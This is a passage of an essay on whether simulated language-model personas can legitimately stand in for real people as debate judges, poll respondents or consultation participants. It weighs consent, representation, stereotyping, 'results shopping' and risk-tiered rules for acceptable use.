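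A persona judge predicts what students would think after hearing the debate's arguments, which most students have not heard. If those arguments would persuade students, the persona votes for a law they currently oppose. Politicians also sometimes go against their constituents, and Pitkin proposed judging them by the reasons they give for doing so. A persona can give reasons too, but students who find them poor can do nothing about it.

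Human judges, like simulated personas, often have no authorisation to represent others. Nobody elects the thousand people in an opinion poll, or the members of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to discuss a policy and make recommendations. But unlike even an accurate persona, these people speak for themselves, they agreed to take part, they can object to how a question is put, and in a fair lottery any other citizen could have been in their place.

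When a developer uses the verdict to train a model, the students probably don't know that the persona exists. But no developer would have consulted them about each of several thousand training debates, so they lose less than they would if the ministry skipped a consultation.

### Consent and the power to object

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that explored replacing human participants with models. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited lower cost, and eight cited more diverse data, for instance from simulating women or racial minorities.

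Agnew and colleagues object that real participants have some power over a project because they can withhold their data, withdraw, complain or report the researchers to a regulator. A simulated participant can do none of this, so the power passes to the developers, and improving the model would not change that. This is especially a problem for the claim that simulation increases diversity, because researchers have often excluded or exploited the groups they now propose to simulate.

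The argument against using personas to represent people is strongest when a persona replaces someone the designer would otherwise have asked. If a developer replaces 200 human judges with personas because personas are cheaper, those people lose whatever influence they had. The argument is weaker for an experiment that needs millions of verdicts, because people would never have given each one. Even there, a persona may misrepresent the people it stands for, and they cannot correct it.

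In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models playing real politicians sometimes used facts from a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position that the politician had not taken in the vote. A digital twin of a real nurse could make the same mistake, and there would be no public voting record to prove it wrong.

Agnew and colleagues suggest letting participants help set the agenda and then supervise their AI substitutes. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a public website. An AI agent interviews each user, then writes opinions and ranks proposals in online deliberations while the user is away. Users can edit or withdraw anything the agent wrote, and they receive a weekly email highlighting an action that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through one of the site's own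 agents, only 8 revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, but the opinions give some reason to doubt it. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unsupervised began with the same phrase. Correcting an agent's profile also changed only its future opinions. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to design such an agent may lead people to trust it too much. The right to correct a persona is worth having, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the persona. A designer would probably learn more by paying a few dozen students to review verdicts than by publishing the student persona and waiting for complaints.

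### Groups or viewpoints

Choosing which viewpoints sit on a panel is a moral decision because simulated viewpoints can essentialise groups, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned. A real student who fits the label "devout Muslim" may be thinking mostly of a disabled brother. The political theorist Iris Marion Young saw a similar problem with human representatives, since someone who speaks for Latinos may in practice leave out gay and lesbian Latinos. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recommends testing personas on people whose commitments pull in different directions, such as religious progressives, because no single stereotype can produce their views.

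Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, finds the idea of a "person with demographics" odd. Researchers complain that models attribute the same answer to everyone in a demographic category, and Recht asks whether the model or the question is at fault. Asking what a 68-year-old white nurse thinks about assisted dying assumes that such nurses share a view.

A designer could instead assign the seats to viewpoints, which value profiles can help identify. In 2008, John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed that representatives could stand for discourses, meaning shared sets of assumptions and judgments. This may help when not everyone affected can take part. One seat might represent the belief that life is a trust from God, which many Christians share with Muslims. Another might represent the worry that dependent people will feel pressure to die, which the nurse shares with many disability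 campaigners.

A designer makes a narrower claim by saying that the panel's verdicts show how an argument bears on the debate, not what any student thinks. The drawback is that the verdicts no longer indicate how many people hold each view, or which of them would have to live with the result. Someone must also still choose the viewpoints.

Jane Mansbridge, a theorist of representation, argued that disadvantaged groups need representatives from their own ranks in some circumstances, including when they distrust more privileged groups and when their interests are not yet fully formed. Language model personas are least useful in these cases. People who distrust a ministry have little reason to trust its model of them, and people who haven't yet worked out what they want have no settled opinion for a model to learn.

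### What people gain by taking part

In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the organisation's survey methods, explains why it interviews only real people. Part of her answer is about accuracy. The rest would hold even if a simulation were perfectly accurate, because she says that polls give the public a voice and that asking real people is a core part of their purpose.

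Pew conducts polls, so its preference is no surprise, but the argument is good when a public decision is at stake. A nurse who answers a consultation can bring up something nobody thought to ask about, such as how hard it is to find a second doctor on a night shift.

Low and colleagues add that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. Nurses who read the debate may change their minds and then argue with their colleagues. If a language model playing a nurse reads it instead, no real nurses hear the arguments, so a ministry that acts on the verdict may find that the public still holds the objections the debate was meant to answer.

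Recht distinguishes forecasts from measurements. A forecast predicts something countable, such as ballots, and a modeller can make one without talking to anybody, whereas a measurement needs something real to measure. Recht thinks models forecast very well, but he cannot see what silicon samples measure, and he has similar doubts about polls of people. Those doubts weaken any defence of polls based on their precision, but not the argument about voice, since a person who answers a poll has at least said something.

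A persona judge's verdict makes most sense as a prediction of how real students would judge the same transcript. If nobody intends to compare it with the students' verdicts, it is hard to say what it is about.

### The judge that would decide instead

If personas were rejected for these reasons, most training debates would use a default judge instead, which nobody authorised either. Neuman points out that a model which consistently favours rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the norms of educated professional institutions, and that calling it unbiased makes one moral outlook the standard for all the others. The European Parliament study used personas to counter this kind of default lean, although it rejects using models for actual political decisions.

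This is a good reason to prefer a varied panel to a default judge when those are the only two options, but not to prefer either to people. The default judge also has an advantage, since nobody will mistake its verdict for a Muslim student's. A panel of named characters looks like a consultation with real people, and naming the seats after arguments instead of characters would make that mistake less likely.

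Personas are also cheap enough to run on every debate, so a developer could use them to decide which debates need human judges. Suppose people would divide sharply over 1,000 of 10,000 debates, and the budget covers human judges for 200. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 of the contested debates. If the personas disagree with one another on 60% of the contested debates and 15% of the rest, the developer could flag those 1,950 debates, of which 600 are contested. A random sample of 200 from the flagged debates would include about 62 contested ones.

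These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the danger as well as the benefit. The personas agree on the other 400 contested debates, so no person sees them, and many of these probably concern groups that the model portrays badly. Keeping 50 of the 200 places for unflagged debates would lower the number of contested debates found to about 49, but it would give a rough estimate of how many the personas miss.

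Another drawback of cheap simulations is that people can rerun them until they get the answer they want. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues warn in *Fake Plastic Voters* (2026) of this "results shopping" inside political parties. A ministry could do it too, since a persona panel is much easier to rerun than a citizens' assembly. Publishing every run would make this harder to hide.

### Which uses are acceptable

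Novelli and colleagues wrote rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups of voters. The rules depend first on the group's purpose. A party that wants to see how people form their views by talking to each other needs real people, whatever the stakes. If it wants to compare options, such as draft messages, simulation can help, but the requirements get stricter as the risk grows. Personas created with a simple prompt are enough for internal brainstorming. Once the results guide real choices, the personas must be based on voter data, and preferably corrected by real people. Where an error could spread widely and do serious damage, the party may use a simulation to decide what to test, but it must run the test on people before acting.

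Finding objections is the least risky use of persona judges, because a false objection wastes a few minutes while a missed one may do far more harm. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds that simulation is ready for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

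*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. It found that the agents produced varied and reasoned arguments even when their opinions did not reliably match the population's. A simulated panel can therefore supply useful objections even if its votes don't reliably reflect public opinion. Those objections would also help a manipulator, and Novelli and colleagues would forbid parties to simulate a rival's voters to design attacks.

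Piloting a debate protocol with simulated judges is fairly safe for finding faults that would trouble any careful reader, such as an ambiguous question or a missing fact. Researchers can then fix these faults before paying hundreds of people to read the transcript. Using simulated judges to choose between two debate formats is riskier because one format may suit models better than people, so the final comparison needs human judges. Novelli and colleagues expect parties that rely on simulation to lose their skill at interpreting real discussions, and a research team could lose it too.

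Verdicts used as training signals are harder to assign to a level of risk. A single verdict has little effect, but thousands of them shape a system that millions of people may use. That fits the highest level of risk in *Fake Plastic Voters*, although the paper was written with campaigns in mind. Under the paper's rule, human judges would have to decide a random sample of debates throughout training, and the developer would have to stop if the personas' verdicts drifted away from those of the human judges.

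People cannot consent to every training debate, but they could authorise the procedure. A citizens' assembly might choose which viewpoints the panel includes, review some verdicts every few months and have the power to remove a persona. This would give the panel some of the authorisation and accountability that Pitkin described, and the assembly's workload need not grow with the number of debates. Experience with Habermolt suggests that the reviewers would need pay or a formal duty, because volunteers seldom check.

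More accurate simulation does not remove the objection to using it for decisions that bind people. Neuman argues that a government cannot meet its obligation to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) presents a new method for building personas but cautions against using simulated samples as a substitute for surveys, particularly for groups that are under-represented in training data.

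*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) raises the possibility that policy and law could come to reflect the responses of synthetic populations rather than those of the people they govern. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the campaign scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley describes a possible feedback loop in which leaders learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and repeat it to the public, whose sense of reality becomes partly artificial. If people came to believe what they heard, later surveys would seem to confirm the simulation.

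The hardest case is people who cannot be consulted, such as patients with advanced dementia if an assisted-dying law applied to them. Someone such as a court-appointed guardian can still act for them and be held accountable. A simulated persona might help the guardian notice an objection, but the guardian would still make the decision, and a court could remove her for making it badly.
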